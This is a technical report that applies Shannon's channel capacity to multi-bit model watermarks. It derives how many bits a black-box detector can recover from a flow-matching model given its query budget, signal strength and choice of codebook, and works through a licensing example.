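# How many bits a model watermark can carry: channel capacity and black-box detection

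## Model watermarks and noisy channels: the background

A model watermark is a keyed signal that the owner of a trained machine-learning model builds into it to recognise the model, or a copy of it, later. Owners want one because training a model costs much more than copying it. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the early methods, distinguishes two degrees of access. With white-box access, a verifier can inspect the suspect model's parameters. With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs to an online service and see the outputs. Black-box access is the usual situation after a theft, since a thief has little reason to publish the parameters.

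This report uses one example throughout. An owner licenses a model to 1,000 firms and marks each firm's copy with a different number. Later, an online service appears whose answers look suspiciously like the model's. The owner can query the service as any customer can, and wants to know whether it runs one of the 1,000 copies and, if so, which firm's.

Ten binary digits are enough to number the firms, since 2^10 = 1,024. This string of digits is the *message*, and its length in bits is L. Writing the message into a copy is called *embedding*. It takes extra training and a *key*, a secret used in both marking and reading. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general method. The owner keeps training the model on its original task but adds a second term to the loss (the quantity that training drives down). This term is small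 only when the model's responses, read with the key, encode the message. A weight on the term sets how much ordinary performance the owner will risk. To read the mark, the verifier looks for the message that makes the second term smallest for the suspect model.

A *black-box detector* reads the watermark from the model's responses alone, using at most N queries, its *query budget*. Its key is often a set of *triggers*, chosen inputs to which the marked model gives prearranged answers. In *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (Wang, 2026), the key instead fixes which directions in the model's output the detector measures and which signal stands for each message. The signal for one message is its *codeword*, and the full set of signals is the *codebook*. Wang assumes that everyone knows the procedures and that only the key is secret.

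Early black-box marks carried no message. *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018) tested methods in which the owner sends a set of key images, counts how many receive the prearranged label, and declares the mark present if the count passes a threshold. A mark that can only be present or absent is called *zero-bit*. In the licensing case, it would show that the service runs one of the owner's copies, but not which of the 1,000 firms' copies it is. A *multi-bit* mark carries a string, so it can distinguish between the firms.

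### The same parts in Shannon's picture

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the paper that founded information theory, divides a communication system into five parts, with noise entering at the middle one, the channel. A watermarking scheme fits this division closely.

| Shannon's part | In a model watermark | In the licensing case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the message | The owner's list of messages | A ten-bit licensee number |
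| Transmitter, or encoder | The key turns the message into a codeword, and training writes it into the model | The owner marks one firm's copy |
| Channel | The model and its query interface, up to the moment of reading | The copy as the suspect service runs it |
| Noise | Everything else that shapes the responses | See below |
| Receiver, or decoder | The black-box detector | The owner's queries and calculations |
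| Destination | Whoever acts on the result | The owner, or a court |

MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the disk drive as an example of a noisy channel, even though the data stays in one place. The user writes a file and reads it back later, and some bits may have flipped in between. A marked model is a channel in the same sense. The idea of watermarking as communication is older than model watermarks. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) quotes a 2006 textbook by Cox and colleagues that defines multi-bit watermarking as the "reliable transmission of a message over an unreliable ...".

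### Where the noise comes from

Wang's marks go into flow-matching models, generators that turn random noise into an image or a sound by following a learned velocity from point to point. A query submits a point x and a time t, and the model returns a velocity. Wang writes the marked model's response as a sum:

v(x, t) = u(x, t) + η(x, t) + ε s(x, t)

Here u is the answer the clean model would have given, s is the keyed signal for the message, ε is the signal's strength, and η is the error left over because training never reaches its target exactly. Only the term ε s is useful to the detector.

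The model's ordinary behaviour, u, counts as noise because the detector draws its inputs at random. A flow-matching model returns the same velocity each time it receives the same input, but the clean answer varies from one input to the next, and that variation is added to the mark. A language model that samples its words adds randomness of its own. The training residual η causes a different problem, because it can leave some bits of the message weaker than others from the start.

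After release, a licensee may also prune the model (delete its small weights), round its weights to fewer digits, fine-tune it on new data, or train a new model to imitate its answers. Some of this is ordinary engineering, and some may be an attempt to remove the watermark.

More queries average out the noise from variation between inputs, but they don't recover a bit that training failed to write or that fine-tuning erased. Li and colleagues similarly note that an attack can cause identical errors in every round of reading, in which case repeating the reading does not remove them.

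### Entropy, mutual information, rate and capacity

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives. *Entropy* extends the count to any set of alternatives. If message m has probability p(m), the entropy of the message M is

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

and it measures how uncertain the owner is before making any query. With 1,024 equally likely numbers it is exactly 10 bits. Prior suspicion lowers it. If only four firms are in question, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 (the figures come from an example of Shannon's), the entropy is 1.75 bits, where four equally suspect firms would give 2.

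Let Y stand for everything the detector observes. Some uncertainty about the message usually remains, and its average is the conditional entropy H(M|Y), which Shannon named the equivocation. The difference is the *mutual information*:

I(M; Y) = H(M) − H(M|Y)

Mutual information is the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the message. If a reading always narrows 1,024 equally likely firms to four equally likely ones, it reveals 8 of the 10 bits needed to identify the firm, so the owner still cannot tell which of the four it is.

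The *rate* of a code is the number of message bits it sends per use of the channel. *Capacity* is the largest mutual information between the channel's input and output, per use, over all ways of choosing the input. Shannon proved that for every rate below capacity there are codes that make the probability of error as small as one likes, and that no code can do this at a rate above capacity. This was surprising because repeating a message many times reduces errors but also drives the rate towards zero, and one might have expected the same of every method.

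For a model watermark, a "use of the channel" can mean one codeword symbol, one query, one generated word or a complete reading, so a capacity figure means little without its unit. Shannon's theorem also concerns long codewords, whereas a licensee number is short, so capacity is an upper limit that a real scheme will usually fall short of. Both the signal and the noise must also be limited. The signal is limited by a *distortion budget*, the largest change in the model's quality or output distribution that the owner will accept. For the noise, Li and colleagues assume that an attacker makes the change that most damages the watermark while lowering the model's performance by no more than a fixed amount δ. They define capacity as the information that still gets through. A larger δ allows the attacker more changes, so capacity can only fall or stay the same.

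### Two small channels

Suppose the detector reads each codeword bit wrongly with probability p, independently, and equally often for 0s and 1s. This is the *binary symmetric channel*. Its capacity per codeword bit is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.1, the two terms of H(p) are 0.332 and 0.137, which add up to 0.469, so the capacity is 0.531 bits per transmitted bit. The capacity is this low even though nine bits in ten arrive intact, because the detector cannot identify the wrong ones. Shannon's example uses 1,000 binary symbols a second and an error rate of 1%. About 990 symbols a second arrive correctly, but the channel carries only 919 bits a second. At an error rate of 50%, half the symbols still arrive correctly, but guessing by coin toss would do as well, so the capacity is zero.

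The simplest defence is to write every bit three times and take a majority vote. For p = 0.1, MacKay calculates that this reduces the error per bit to about 3% and the rate to one third. If a ten-bit licensee number is written once, all ten bits are read correctly with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. Writing it three times takes 30 codeword bits and raises that probability to about 75%. *Bit accuracy*, the share of single bits read correctly, rises from 90% to 97%, while *message recovery*, the share of trials in which every bit is right, more than doubles. A scheme can therefore have high bit accuracy and still rarely identify the right firm.

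The *Gaussian channel* is the standard model for outputs that are real numbers. The received value is the transmitted value plus bell-curve noise, and the capacity per value is

C = (1/2) log₂(1 + SNR)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average power of the signal divided by that of the noise. (Shannon stated the result per second for a channel of bandwidth W, as W log₂(1 + SNR); such a channel takes 2W samples a second, hence the half.) An SNR of 3 gives one bit, an SNR of 1 gives half a bit, and an SNR of 0.1 gives only 0.07. A watermark has to stay small for the sake of the model's quality, so a single query will often sit at the weak end of this scale, where capacity is nearly proportional to SNR. Halving the signal's amplitude there costs about three quarters of the information. Wang models the averaged reading of a marked generator as a Gaussian channel whose noise shrinks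 as the queries accumulate.

A detector that takes a real-valued score and keeps only its sign turns a Gaussian channel into a binary symmetric one. Gesny and Giboulot found this arrangement in current image watermarks, where one neural network adds a mark to a finished picture and another reads it. The scores cluster around +ϱ or −ϱ with a spread σ, and the binary channel's error rate depends on ϱ/σ. For Meta's VideoSeal, they measured a capacity of 0.85 message bits per codeword bit on untouched images and 0.21 after cropping. The Gaussian formula allows about 1.18 and 0.29 at the same signal-to-noise ratios. Part of the gap comes from sending only two signal values and discarding the size of each score. The same arithmetic applies to any detector that reduces a score to a yes or a no, including one that looks for a mark in a model rather than in a picture.

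### What the detector gets to see

How much a query can reveal depends first on the kind of response. A classifier that returns only a class label is a narrow channel. Li and colleagues note that with eight classes, each trigger can carry at most three bits, because there are only eight possible replies.

*Real-valued outputs* have no such fixed limit, and noise sets the bound instead. Wang's detector receives a velocity vector for each query. It projects the vector onto the secret directions, weights it by a known function of time, averages over the queries and picks the codeword that correlates best with the result. This method requires the service to expose those vectors, and many services return only a finished image or text.

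The remaining option is to read the mark from generated text or images. *ArcMark* (2026) treats watermarking a language model's text as a channel-coding problem, and describes an earlier scheme, MPAC, that illustrates the channel clearly. MPAC assigns each new token (a word or a fragment of one) to a pseudorandom position in the message, and the symbol at that position determines which part of the vocabulary the sampler will favour. The verifier later counts which part came up most often for each position. This requires enough text, but no special inputs. However, the sampling rule is part of the software around the model, so a licensee who holds the weights can leave it out. It becomes a model watermark in the sense used here only if training builds its effect into the weights. Stable Signature, an image method that Wang cites, builds its mark into the weights by training the part of the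 generator that produces the final picture.

### Why message length is not capacity

The watermarking literature has long used "capacity" in a simpler sense than channel capacity. Chen, Rouhani and colleagues described it in 2018 as the ability to embed a large amount of information, and Xue and colleagues defined it in much the same way. *BlackMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) presents what it describes as the first black-box method to carry a multi-bit string, and measures the method's capacity as K log₂ B for a signature of K symbols in base B. By this measure, a binary signature of 50 symbols has a capacity of 50 bits.

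The formula gives the entropy of the signature when all signatures are equally likely. It has no term for noise, so an owner could double the figure by writing twice as many symbols, even if no one could read them. If a share e of the L bits comes out wrong, Li and colleagues show that the capacity is at most L(1 − H(e)), with equality when the model carries each bit independently. At a 10% error rate, a 50-bit signature has a capacity of at most 26.6 bits. At a 50% error rate, the capacity is zero however long the signature is.

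BlackMarks also shows that the count can mislead in a less obvious way, because an unmarked model can return almost the whole signature. The system sorts a classifier's labels into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. To write a 0, the owner takes a picture from the 0 group, perturbs it so that the original model puts it in the 1 group, and then trains the marked model to give the true label. To read the signature, the owner sends the K pictures and notes the group of each returned label. When Chen and colleagues sent 50 such pictures to six unmarked ImageNet classifiers, one of them returned 49 of the 50 bits correctly. Their rule requires all 50, so they did not count this as a false detection.

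But the unmarked model contained no signature. It probably gave the true labels because the perturbations did not cause it to misclassify the pictures, and the true labels spell out the signature because the owner chose the pictures to match. Whoever holds the pictures already knows the string. The owner can use the replies to help show whether a model carries that particular string, but cannot find out which of 1,000 strings it carries without trying 1,000 sets of pictures. So for someone who already holds the signature's key, the mutual information between the 50-bit signature and the replies is zero.

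### Three questions for one detector

The example raises three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether the service carries any of the owner's marks; whether it carries the mark of firm 417, which the owner already suspects; and which of the 1,000 marks it carries.

Detecting a mark depends on a different quantity from naming a user or extracting a payload. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this difference for marks in generated output. Detection depends on how far marked output lies from unmarked output, while naming one user among many and extracting a payload both depend on mutual information. Li and colleagues prove that, under a single scheme, there are text lengths at which detection is almost certain to succeed and naming the user is almost certain to fail. The reverse can also happen, since a scheme may let the key holder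 recover the message while its output looks entirely ordinary to everyone else.

Checking one named suspect is a narrower task than naming a firm. The detector compares the reading with a single codeword, and the owner's main concern is how often an unmarked model would match it by chance. Naming a firm takes about ten bits of information, and a decoder that picks the best-fitting message will return one even if the model has no mark. Gesny and Giboulot require that content without a mark decode to a random message. In the licensing case, 1,000 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings belong to a firm, so an owner who ran such a decoder on an unrelated model without testing for a mark would accuse an innocent licensee about 98 times in 100.

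## How the query budget limits the information a detector gains

Identifying one firm among 1,000 takes about ten bits, which the owner has to recover from a limited number of queries. In the revision of 30 November 2026, Wang calculates how much information those queries can provide for flow matching. This case is convenient because the marked model's response is a simple sum of signal and background, so Shannon's Gaussian channel applies almost directly. Wang finds that past a certain point, the information grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

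### What the detector measures

A flow-matching model learns from pairs, each consisting of a vector of random noise, x₀, and a training example, x₁, such as a picture written as a list of D numbers (3,072 for the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10). The training program picks a time t between 0 and 1, takes the point (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ on the straight line from x₀ to x₁, and trains the network to predict the line's direction, x₁ − x₀. Many such lines pass near any one point, and the network can't tell them apart, so it learns their average direction. That average, as a function of position and time, is the *velocity field*. To generate a picture, a program starts from fresh noise and follows the field from t = 0 to t = 1 in small steps, usually 100 in Wang's tests.

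The watermark is a small extra push, the same at every position:

ε sin(2πt) P c

The codeword c for the message is a unit vector of k numbers. The owner uses the key to generate P, a table with D rows and k columns that are at right angles to each other. P turns the codeword into one direction in the D-dimensional space of pictures. The push has strength ε and goes along this direction in the first half of the journey, then back in the second half. The sine is public, but P and the codebook are secret.

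The owner writes the push into the weights by training a copy of the model to return the clean velocity plus the push. Training with an ordinary squared-error loss reproduces little of the push, because the k secret directions are a tiny part of the output. In one of Wang's tests, with 32 secret directions among 3,072, a push with an intended strength of 1.5 had a fitted strength of 0.04. Adding a second penalty that counts the error in the secret directions separately raised the fitted strength to 1.42. For detection, ε is the fitted strength rather than the intended one.

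Reading then takes four steps:

1. Draw N random points and times, and request the model's velocity at each.
2. Project each velocity onto the k secret directions, which reduces D numbers to k.
3. Multiply the k numbers by sin(2πt), using that query's own t.
4. Average over the N queries, and choose the message whose codeword correlates best with the average.

The third step multiplies by the same sine. Without it, the forward and backward pushes would cancel when the times are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the detector would find nothing. The multiplication turns sin(2πt) into sin²(2πt), which is never negative and averages 1/2, so the signal after averaging is (ε/2)c.

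Reading a watermark by correlation goes back to the spread-spectrum method of Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997) in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*. They spread a keyed pattern over many coefficients of an image and detected it by correlating the image with the pattern, using the original image as a reference. In Wang's scheme, the corresponding reference is an estimate of the clean model's average response, which the owner can subtract before decoding.

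### The Gaussian model

After step 4 and before the choice of a message, the detector holds k numbers, which form the vector

ŝ = (ε/2) c + b + ξ

The term b is the average that the clean model would give after the same projection and multiplication, and it does not depend on the message. The term ξ is the chance deviation from that average due to the particular N points the detector drew. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the background for one query (a table of how much each of the k numbers varies and how they vary together), the covariance of ξ is Σ/N, so more queries reduce the noise without changing the signal.

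Let the message M be random, so that the codeword is random too, and let Q be the codeword's covariance matrix.

Since b is a constant, subtracting it changes no information, and the detector may as well hold Y = (ε/2)c + ξ. The mutual information is then

I(M; Y) = h(Y) − h(ξ)

where h is the differential entropy, the version of entropy for quantities that vary continuously. The second term is h(ξ) because someone who already knows the message knows the codeword, and the only uncertainty left in Y is the noise.

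The covariance of Y is (ε²/4)Q + Σ/N, because the signal and the noise are independent. Y itself is not Gaussian, since it comes from a finite set of codewords with some noise around each. But among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, so h(Y) is at most ½ log₂ of (2πe)^k times the determinant of that covariance. The noise is Gaussian by assumption, so its entropy is exactly ½ log₂ of (2πe)^k times the determinant of Σ/N. Subtracting cancels the constants and leaves

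I(M; ŝ) ≤ ½ log₂ det( I + (N ε²/4) Σ^(−1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) )

where the I on the right is the k-by-k identity matrix. There is also a simpler limit. No observation can reveal more about a message than there is to know, so I(M; ŝ) ≤ H(M), and the smaller of the two limits applies. With 1,000 equally likely firms the cap is just under ten bits, whatever the first formula gives.

The square root of the covariance's determinant is proportional to the volume of the cloud of points it describes, so the formula compares the volume that all possible readings fill with the volume that noise fills around a single codeword. *Capacity of wireless channels*, a textbook chapter on the same channel, derives the capacity formula by counting how many noise spheres fit without overlap into the larger sphere of received signals. The logarithm of that count is the number of bits.

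### What the bound assumes

The detector has to draw its queries independently from a distribution that does not depend on the message, which is easy to arrange. If it instead sends one input 4,000 times, it gets the same answer each time, so it has one noisy reading rather than an average of 4,000. Similar inputs cause a milder version of this problem.

The Gaussian noise is an approximation based on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities with finite variance tend towards a bell curve. It is therefore more accurate at 4,096 queries than at 32. The model also replaces the sample average of sin²(2πt) with its expected value of 1/2. The typical deviation is about an eighth of that value at 32 queries and about 1% at 4,096. This probably matters little, because it changes the signal's size but not its direction. Noise must also be present in every secret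 direction, because the formula would allow unlimited information from one query in a direction with no background variation.

The most worrying assumption is that the background b is fixed. The proof drops b because it is a known constant, but a detector with no estimate of b, or a poor one, cannot tell this offset from signal. The model also omits the training residual η or includes it in the background shared by all messages, although η is specific to one marked copy and stays the same in every query.

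### A worked example

Suppose that the noise is equally strong in all k directions and independent between them, with variance σ² for one query. Let s = ε²/(4σ²), the signal-to-noise ratio of a single query, which divides the energy of the whole codeword by the noise in one direction. The best use of the signal is then to spread it evenly over the k directions, and the bound becomes

(k/2) log₂(1 + N s/k)

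This is k copies of the Gaussian channel's (1/2) log₂(1 + SNR), each with a share 1/k of the signal. Leaving aside the cap H(M), the formula gives these limits in bits:

| N s | k = 32 | k = 128 | k without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 50 | 100 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 201 | 721 |
| 4,000 | 112 | 321 | 2,885 |
| 16,000 | 143 | 447 | 11,542 |

Each row has four times as many queries as the row above. With 32 directions, the increases from one row to the next, before rounding, are 30.0, 31.5 and 31.9 bits, approaching 32. With 128 directions, they are 101, 120 and 126 bits, approaching 128. So in the long run, each quadrupling of the query budget adds one bit per direction.

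More directions help as long as each still gets a usable share of the signal. *Capacity of wireless channels* describes the same pattern for radio bandwidth. Extra bandwidth adds a lot of capacity while the signal per unit of bandwidth is strong but very little when it is weak, so even infinite bandwidth gives a finite capacity. For the watermark, that limit is N s/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 N s, which gives 721 bits when N s = 1,000. A real model cannot reach this limit because k cannot exceed the number of outputs. With all 3,072 outputs of a CIFAR-10 model as secret directions, the same N s would allow about 624 bits.

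The last column also grows in proportion to N, not log N, as do the other columns at first. While N s is well below k, each query adds about 0.72 s bits, and growth becomes logarithmic only when N s passes k. The licensing example falls in the roughly linear range, where ten bits require N s of at least 17 with k = 32 and at least 15 with k = 128. With a signal as weak as s = 0.01, that would take around 1,700 queries for k = 32 and 1,500 for k = 128.

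Long messages need more queries when there are fewer directions. With k = 32, a 64-bit message needs N s of at least 480 and a 128-bit message at least 8,160, so doubling the message length multiplies the queries by 17. With k = 128, the same two lengths need 128 and 384. An owner who wants long messages should therefore try to add directions before adding queries, provided training can write to all of them.

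These numbers are all necessary but not sufficient. A particular code may not reach the bound, and Wang's two main codebooks, the orthogonal code and the hypercube code, each also limit how many messages fit into k directions.

### Why the growth is logarithmic

Every query reads the same codeword, which the owner embedded in the model once and the detector cannot change. N queries are therefore equivalent to one use of a k-dimensional channel with N times the signal-to-noise ratio, rather than N uses of the channel.

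Radio engineers know this situation well. If several antennas pick up one transmission, each adds its own noise to the same symbol, and the signal model, as the course notes *Receive diversity* point out, is fundamentally that of repetition coding. Repetition makes a reading reliable but adds few bits. Averaging N readings divides the noise's standard deviation by √N, so the detector can tell apart about √N times as many signal levels in each direction. *Capacity of wireless channels* makes this precise for a single direction: repetition stays reliable only as long as the number of levels grows more slowly than √N. The total is thus on the order of log₂ √N bits, or half of log₂ N. Four times the queries halve the noise and double the number of levels, and doubling the levels is worth one bit. With k directions the detector gets this gain k times over, which is the factor k/2 in the formula.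 (More exactly, Wang shows that the factor is half the number of independent directions that the codewords actually occupy.)

By contrast, each trigger in a set can carry its own symbol. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) describes the usual way to watermark a classifier with triggers. The owner adds trigger inputs to the ordinary training data, each with a label chosen in advance. The marked model must agree with the unmarked one on nearly all ordinary inputs and return the chosen labels on nearly all triggers. With B classes, one reply can carry at most log₂ B bits, so N different triggers can carry up to N log₂ B bits. For a classifier with ten classes, three triggers have 1,000 combinations of labels, one for each firm in the licensing example.

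This requires all 1,000 copies to share one list of triggers and differ only in the labels. BlackMarks does not meet this condition because each of its signatures has its own trigger pictures.

Noise reduces the information each trigger carries, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of triggers. With two classes and independent errors in one reply out of ten, 100 triggers carry 53 bits and 200 carry 106. In the table, by contrast, going from 201 to 321 bits took four times as many queries. An error-free ten-class trigger set would need about 37 more triggers to gain the same 120 bits.

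But the comparison makes triggers look somewhat better than they are. To get more bits from triggers, the owner has to embed more of them, and the model must learn each one as another exception. The owner can't add triggers once the copy is out of their control, and repeating an old trigger adds no information if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A velocity detector's query budget can be chosen after the theft, though each additional query provides less information than the one before.

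### When part of the error does not average out

Under the formulas so far, enough queries would support a message of any length. This holds only if the noise shrinks to zero, and a fixed error in the marked copy does not shrink. The extension below is not part of Wang's model.

Add to the averaged reading a second error, with variance τ² in each direction, which is the same in every query. Suppose that the detector does not know it, and that it is Gaussian and independent of the message. The total noise variance per direction is then σ²/N + τ². Let N₀ = σ²/τ², the number of queries at which the two parts are equal. The proof goes through as before, and the bound has the same form with N replaced by

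N N₀/(N + N₀)

This effective number of queries is always below N₀, so the bound levels off at (k/2) log₂(1 + N₀ s/k) as the detector makes more queries.

If N₀ s = 1,000, the effective value of N s at N = N₀ is 500, and the bound is 65 bits for k = 32 and 147 bits for k = 128. With 4N₀ queries, the bound rises to 75 and 183 bits. With unlimited queries, it rises to 80 and 201 bits, the values the original formula gives for N₀ queries. All queries beyond N₀ together can add at most half a bit per direction.

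Mobile networks have a limit of the same form. *Capacity of wireless channels* gives the example of users in neighbouring cells who share a frequency. If they all transmit more strongly, the interference rises along with the signal, so the ratio of signal to interference plus noise approaches a fixed ceiling.

There is good evidence that such a ceiling matters in practice. Wang embedded 128-bit messages with k = 128 and measured the signal at about 1.04 times the root mean square of the clean velocity along the same direction. If the background is about equally strong in all 128 directions, s is close to 1.1, and 4,096 queries give an N s of roughly 4,500. The original bound then allows about 330 bits. Each bit's signal would also be nearly six times the standard deviation of the averaged noise, so noise should almost never flip a sign. Yet about 3% of the bits came out wrong, enough to ruin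 nearly every complete message. When Wang raised the query count, the scores of some bits settled more and more firmly on the wrong side of zero.

A systematic error with a standard deviation slightly over half the signal's size in each direction would produce an error rate of about 3%. With that value, the extended formula gives a ceiling of about 140 bits instead of 330 and rising. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the error follows a bell curve and is equally large everywhere. Still, it puts the 128-bit message close to the limit, whereas the original bound puts it well below.

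A systematic error counts as noise only while the detector does not know it. The owner can query every marked copy as often as necessary before release, so the owner could keep training until every bit has the right sign, or store each copy's actual reading and compare a suspect model's reading with it. Wang does something related for the larger image and audio models, where the training target compensates for the clean model's average response. Neither remedy helps against errors that appear later, such as when a licensee fine-tunes the copy.

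### What a stronger signal costs

The budget N and the strength ε enter the bound only through the product N ε². Doubling the strength therefore raises the bound as much as quadrupling the queries. It also helps against systematic error, as long as that error does not grow with the signal. Halving the strength at N s = 1,000 lowers the bound from 201 bits to 100 for k = 128, and from 80 to 50 for k = 32. The distortion budget limits how far the owner can raise the strength.

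Wang bounds the distortion by comparing the distributions of finished outputs. Let ρ be the probability density of the clean model's outputs and ρ′ that of the marked model's. Their distance in total variation is the absolute difference between the two densities, added up over all possible outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. The bound is

‖ρ′ − ρ‖ ≤ ε C

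The factor C measures how steeply the clean density changes along the codeword's direction, added up from t = 0 to t = 1 and weighted by the size of the sine. A small shift in that direction hardly alters the distribution if the density is nearly flat along it, but alters it a lot if the density is sharply peaked.

The proof tracks the difference between the two densities over time. The difference is zero at t = 0, since both models start from the same noise. The push then adds to it at a rate proportional to ε. The flow moves the difference around but cannot enlarge it, because the flow conserves probability. So the final difference is at most the total the push added.

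Any strength ε up to δ/C therefore keeps the distortion within a budget of δ. A stronger signal might also stay within the budget, because εC is only an upper limit on the distortion. At a distance of 0.1, someone who sees one output, equally likely to have come from either model, can identify the model correctly at most 52.5% of the time. An owner who halves δ, and with it ε, needs four times as many queries to get the same information.

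The sine signal changes the output less than a constant signal does because it averages to zero, so its forward and backward pushes largely cancel. To first order, it affects the output only through the part of the flow's sensitivity that changes over time. Wang fitted a sine signal and a constant signal of equal energy to the same model, then removed each one. Removing the sine changed the finished outputs by 1.4% of the signal's energy, while removing the constant signal changed them by 14.1%.

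However, the formula covers only the push, and training changes more than that. In Wang's main CIFAR-10 models with 32-bit messages, the signal was 1.8% of the clean velocity's size, while the total change in the velocity field was 6.6%. More than nine tenths of the change's energy therefore carried no message. This residual adds its own term to the distortion bound. Better training would reduce it without removing any bits from the message, so the quality of a marked model is a poor guide to how much distortion its message requires.

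In principle, a detector could measure a velocity signal at full strength without any change to the finished output. Wang constructs a field that moves each clean trajectory along the codeword's direction and then back, so that it ends where it would have ended without the mark, provided the program follows the field exactly. The trained version had an image error of 0.051% of the clean images' energy, against 0.044% for the ordinary sine signal, because errors in fitting the network and in following the field in steps outweighed the theoretical advantage.

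This workaround is possible only because the detector examines velocities rather than the pictures the customer sees. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) argues that when a detector has to read the message from the finished outputs, a longer message disturbs their distribution whatever method the owner uses to embed it.

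## How the choice of codewords affects what can be recovered

With N s = 50 and 32 secret directions, the information bound allows about 22 bits. Whether a detector recovers that many depends on where the codewords lie. The distortion budget limits the strength of every signal equally, so the codewords all have the same length and the owner can choose only their directions. Noise pushes each reading away from its codeword, and the detector errs when the reading is closer to a different one.

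### From distance to error

Suppose again that the noise is equally strong and independent in all k directions, that the owner has subtracted the clean model's average response, and that the copy has no fixed error. Dividing the averaged reading by the standard deviation of its noise, σ/√N, puts the codeword c at distance √(N s) from the origin. The scaled reading is that point plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

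If all messages are equally likely, the best rule is to choose the codeword nearest to the reading. Wang's decoder follows this rule by picking the codeword with the highest correlation. The squared distance from a reading y to a codeword c is |y|² + |c|² − 2⟨y, c⟩, and only the correlation ⟨y, c⟩ differs between codewords of equal length.

Now take two codewords a distance d apart. After the rescaling they are d√(N s) apart, and the boundary between them lies halfway. Noise at right angles to the line that joins them cannot push a reading across this boundary. Gallager (2006), in *Principles of Digital Communications I*, shows that only the noise along the line matters, so the problem has one dimension however large k is. The detector prefers the wrong codeword when that noise exceeds half the distance, which happens with probability

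Φ(−d√(N s)/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. This function drops very fast. At −2 it is 2.3%, at −3 it is 0.13% and at −5 it is 0.3 in a million, so a modest increase in distance can remove nearly all errors.

### Three ways to place the codewords

An *orthogonal code* gives each complete message its own direction, at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, any two codewords are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Since k dimensions contain only k directions at right angles, the code holds at most k messages, or ⌊log₂ k⌋ whole bits, which is 5 bits for k = 32 and 7 bits for k = 128. If the owner used all 3,072 outputs of a CIFAR-10 model as secret directions, the code would still carry only 11 bits.

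A *hypercube code* gives each bit its own direction and writes the bit as a sign. Each of the L coordinates is +1/√L or −1/√L, so the codewords are the corners of an L-dimensional cube, and k dimensions hold up to k bits. Two messages that differ in one bit are 2/√L apart. For L = 5 this distance is 0.89, for L = 32 it is 0.35 and for L = 128 it is 0.18. The bits share a fixed amount of energy, so each additional bit weakens the others. (Wang also gives these distances for the complete signal, including the sine, which divides both by √2.)

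The third option is to draw a random unit vector for each message. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√k. For k = 32, about two thirds of pairs are within 10 degrees of a right angle. There can be far more than k such vectors, although some pairs get closer as the codebook grows. Among 1,024 random codewords in 32 dimensions, the closest pair will usually be about 0.75 apart, compared with 0.63 for the ten-bit hypercube code, and nearly all other pairs are much further apart. *HDMark* (2026), a watermark for classifiers that represent each class by one very long vector, uses near-orthogonality to help the mark survive later training. That training adds vectors almost at right angles to the secret ones, so it dilutes the mark only a little.

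The drawback of random codewords is that they have no structure to exploit, so the detector has to compare the reading with all 2^L of them. Wang's 20-bit random codebook has about a million entries of 32 numbers each, which a computer can search easily. At 32 bits, the table would hold 137 billion numbers. The owner could avoid storing it by generating each codeword from the key when needed, but the detector would still have to go through 4.3 billion candidates. At 64 bits, the search is infeasible. A hypercube decoder only has to check L signs, because the codeword that correlates best with a reading is the one whose signs all match the reading's.

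### The three codebooks at N s = 50

For an orthogonal code, substituting d = √2 gives a pairwise error of Φ(−√(N s/2)). At N s = 50 this is Φ(−5), or 0.29 in a million. The detector has 2^L − 1 wrong codewords to choose from, and the probability that at least one of them beats the right one is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This is the *union bound*:

P(error) ≤ (2^L − 1) Φ(−√(N s/2))

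For a 5-bit message in 32 directions, 31 times 0.29 gives at most 9 errors in a million readings.

A hypercube code allows an exact answer. A bit comes out right when the noise in its direction is smaller than the signal there, which has probability Φ(√(N s/L)). The noise is independent between directions, so the probability that all L bits are right is

[Φ(√(N s/L))]^L

For L = 5, each bit is wrong with probability 0.08% and the whole message with probability 0.4%, which is over 400 times the orthogonal code's limit at the same energy. For L = 32, each bit is right 89% of the time, but the detector reads the whole message correctly only about 3% of the time. The hypercube is only part of the reason, because no codebook could deliver more than 22 bits in these directions.

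The message length L occurs twice in the formula, and both occurrences make errors more frequent as L grows. A course chapter from EPFL derives the same expression for a radio link that sends one pulse per bit, but each pulse on that link has a fixed energy. Neighbouring codewords therefore stay the same distance apart as the message grows, and errors become more frequent only because each codeword has more neighbours. A watermark has a fixed total energy, so its codewords also move closer together.

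For random codewords, the pairwise error has to be averaged over the possible angles. In 32 dimensions at N s = 50, the average is about 3.5 in a million, twelve times the orthogonal value. It is higher because the few pairs that lie close together cause most of the errors. The union bound then limits the average error over all random codebooks:

| Message | Orthogonal | Random, 32 directions | Hypercube |
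| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 bits | at most 0.0009%, with 32 directions | at most 0.011% | 0.4% |
| 10 bits | at most 0.03%, with 1,024 directions | at most 0.36% | 12% |
| 32 bits | would need 4.3 billion directions | unreliable at this budget | 97% |

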